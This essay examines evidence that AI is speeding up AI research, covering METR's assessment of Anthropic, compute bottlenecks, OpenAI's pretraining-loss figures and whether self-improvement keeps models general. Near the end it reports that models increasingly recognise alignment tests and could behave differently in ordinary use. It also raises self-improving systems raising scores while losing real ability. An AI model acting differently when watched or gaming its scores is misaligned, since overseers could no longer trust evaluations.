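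Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic had become less sure of this because its best tests were too easy to measure further gains. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey about the usefulness of the company's models was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

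### How much work AI must be doing

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms triple what the company gets from it, effective compute grows twelvefold. At twice that pace, it would grow by a factor of 144 (12²). If compute still supplies a factor of 4, algorithms must supply a factor of 36, which is more than three times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. With slightly different assumptions, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts this speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubts about AI's share.

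Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's model, the pace of algorithmic progress depends equally on the square roots of labour and experimental compute. To make progress two to three times as fast without more compute, the company would need four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, keeping up the faster pace would take even more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

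Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold. The agreement with the tenfold figure is encouraging, but METR's criticism of the earlier survey applies here too, since people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Much of the tenfold figure also comes from squaring a rough estimate of how much faster algorithms are advancing. If they were advancing only 1.5 times as fast, the same model would require an initial labour gain of only 2.25 times.

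### Did AI cause the speed-up?

AI companies' progress also sped up in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain it. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed that year because of OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later.

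METR partly agrees. It thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. This is reasonable if the redacted evidence supports it. The public data don't show which explanation is right, because a late benefit from reinforcement learning and growing help from AI would both produce a steeper line after October 2025. The main difference is that the line should stay equally steep in the first case but could become steeper still in the second.

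Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a jump with no lasting change of pace, though someone who looked only at the public models could argue for one. So some acceleration seems likely even on the sceptical readings, although AI could account for much less than 80 per cent of it.

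### Falling loss at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should track how well their base models predict text, before any later training turns them into assistants. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a standard measure called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ)

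N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss, L, is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37 per cent would have a loss of about 0.99, and at 47 per cent the loss would be about 0.76. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

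*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses that OpenAI published, excluding its internal model. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

However, OpenAI measured these losses on its own code. A model that has learned more about programming could score much better without getting any better at predicting medical or legal text, so the results are weak evidence about breadth. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison if OpenAI hasn't corrected for it.

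The slow years before 2026 may also make the acceleration look larger than it was. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If a company made steady progress but released two and a half years' worth of it in six months, its models' loss would seem to fall at five times the true rate, even if human researchers had done all the work.

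Faster falls in loss haven't clearly produced faster gains in ability, either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that OpenAI's losses break their earlier trend but scores on the ECI and another capability index, MCI, do not. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long answers, which a test of next-token prediction can't measure.

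Loss also doesn't measure what developers do after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models with downloadable weights, ability at a given loss rises about 52 per cent as fast as ability at the frontier. On these figures, roughly half of recent progress would have happened even if pretraining had not improved.

### Choosing what to research

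If computing power limits research, an AI could help by choosing experiments that yield more information for the same compute. To do so, it would need good judgement about which questions are worth asking.

Models did badly when METR tested a similar kind of judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added open-ended tasks to the problems METR uses to measure progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

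### Why growth might slow down

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Suppose one round of research takes 12 hours of human work and 12 hours of computing. If AI makes the human work ten times as fast, the round takes 13.2 hours and research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time, research would go only twice as fast. If computing takes just 2.4 of the original 24 hours, the same tenfold speedup in human work makes research 5.3 times as fast, and the maximum possible speedup is tenfold.

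Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, thinks METR's results rule out the tightest compute limits, because Anthropic has already sped up a good deal without a matching increase in compute. But he considers it quite plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Some improvements may work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover them through small experiments.

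Davidson breaks the feedback into stages, and these fit into the growth model. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in AI's ability raises research labour by a per cent, and that 1 per cent more labour raises total research effort by b per cent when compute stays fixed. Suppose also that each 1 per cent of progress makes the next step d per cent harder. Then

r = 1 + ab − d

Growth keeps accelerating only if ab is greater than d. With a at 1.5, b at 0.5 and d at 0.6, r is 1.15. If a shortage of compute lowered b to 0.3, r would fall to 0.85, and each doubling would take longer than the last even though AI was doing more of the research.

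Davidson now thinks *a* is much higher, and *b* somewhat higher, than they seemed before METR's assessment. A sceptic who denies that AI caused the speed-up need not accept the higher *a*, but then has to explain why the same research effort produced more progress than before, which suggests that *d* is lower. Davidson still thinks the outcome could go either way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding.

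Real work may also be harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. METR defines an AI's *time horizon* as how long people take to do the tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

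This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon complete year-long research projects alone. It is weaker evidence against the present speed-up, because a researcher who hands over dozens of one-hour tasks can work much faster even if no model could manage the whole project. But while models can handle only short tasks, people have to keep dividing up the work, and their time could become the next bottleneck.

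### Whether the gains spread

Recent models have improved at much more than coding and AI research. In mathematics, Genewein and colleagues list an AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch. Their other examples include better computer chip circuits and a search for new uses of existing drugs.

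Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025) reports that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20 per cent for physicians working without outside resources. But Microsoft built MAI-DxO for diagnosis, so its success shows that people can build a good diagnostic system from general models, not that a model improved by AI research gets better at medicine as a side effect.

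These gains may depend on how easily developers can check an answer, since reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined, as Newsroom America notes. A computer can check a formal proof, and a published medical case comes with a known diagnosis, so developers can reward the right answers in training. They have no such check for whether an evaluation of an AI model will be useful. This may be why AI diagnoses difficult cases well but designs evaluations badly, even though designing evaluations is much closer to programming. If a self-improving system followed the same pattern, it might specialise in whatever it could grade, even if its original goals were broad.

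Progress on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, fits this explanation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared. It found one on other metrics, but WeirdML V2 scores kept rising at a constant rate. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't concentrated on in reinforcement learning.

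### What correlated scores can hide

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI found that one main dimension accounts for much of the variation between models. A weaker dimension separates models that are good at working as agents from those that are better at mathematics and images. This pattern makes it possible to build an index like the ECI, which gives each model one ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, using the values that best predict all the results.

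A high correlation between abilities is good evidence that they have risen together so far, but the gap between them can still be growing. Suppose four successive models score as follows.

| Model | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 |

The correlation is perfect because each rise of 20 points in coding comes with a rise of 10 in law. Yet the lineage has gone from being better at law to being much better at coding. If model 5 scored 100 in coding and 55 in law, the correlation would still be about 0.92, even though ability in law had started to fall.

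Benchmarks also cover only what somebody chose to test. An ability that companies neither sell nor test could decline without lowering any benchmark score, much as Lenski's bacteria lost abilities that didn't affect their growth on glucose.

### Breadth that people pay for

AI companies deliberately train for breadth because they sell one model to programmers, doctors, lawyers and students. They collect data from many fields, build training tasks for them, and test each new version on a wide range of benchmarks. If a model got much better at AI research and worse at law, its developer would probably notice and retrain it before release. Successive models would therefore look general even if AI-driven improvement tended to make them more specialised.

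The breadth of current models shows that a lineage of models can stay general while AI does more and more of the work of improving it, provided that people keep selecting for breadth. It doesn't show that self-improvement itself preserves generality. It does count against the view that a system must become narrower as it gets better at AI research, because models have improved at AI research and many other things at the same time.

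A fairer test would remove the human pressure. Researchers could let AI choose the data and training tasks for one line of models, with the sole goal of making them better at AI research, while people trained another line for breadth with the same amount of compute. They would then compare the two lines on subjects not used to train or select either line. No company has published such a test, and a full-scale one would use an enormous amount of compute to produce a model that might not sell.

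### Who would grade a better system?

Even a system with the goal of staying general would need a way to check whether it had. Genewein and colleagues warn that recursive improvement could stall or degenerate without a measure of general ability that keeps working as systems get better. It would stall if the tests could no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones, and degenerate if the system kept making changes that raised its score but reduced its real ability, as agents with a wrong target do in Lo and Zhao's model.

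Anthropic's internal benchmarks are already nearly saturated, so they can't measure much further improvement. When a model solves 98 of 100 problems, its successor can gain at most two points, however much better it is. Deciding whether a model has passed a threshold then becomes a matter of judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

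Harder tests take more human work, and a pass may be misleading. METR's notes report that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified. They also report that models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in ordinary use.

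Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It needs no answer key, and it can keep falling long after a model has passed human level at most tasks. But it covers only pretraining, and which abilities count depends on the choice of text. Because the loss is an average, a large gain on code could hide a decline on medical text. A company could track the loss in each field separately, but someone would still have to choose the fields.

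At present, people decide what to test. None of the evaluations that AI designed for METR was good enough to use, so AI can't yet supply the tests it would need to improve itself without people. An AI that learned to write good tests would remove one of the main obstacles to doing so, and its choice of what to test would then determine how general its successors stayed.
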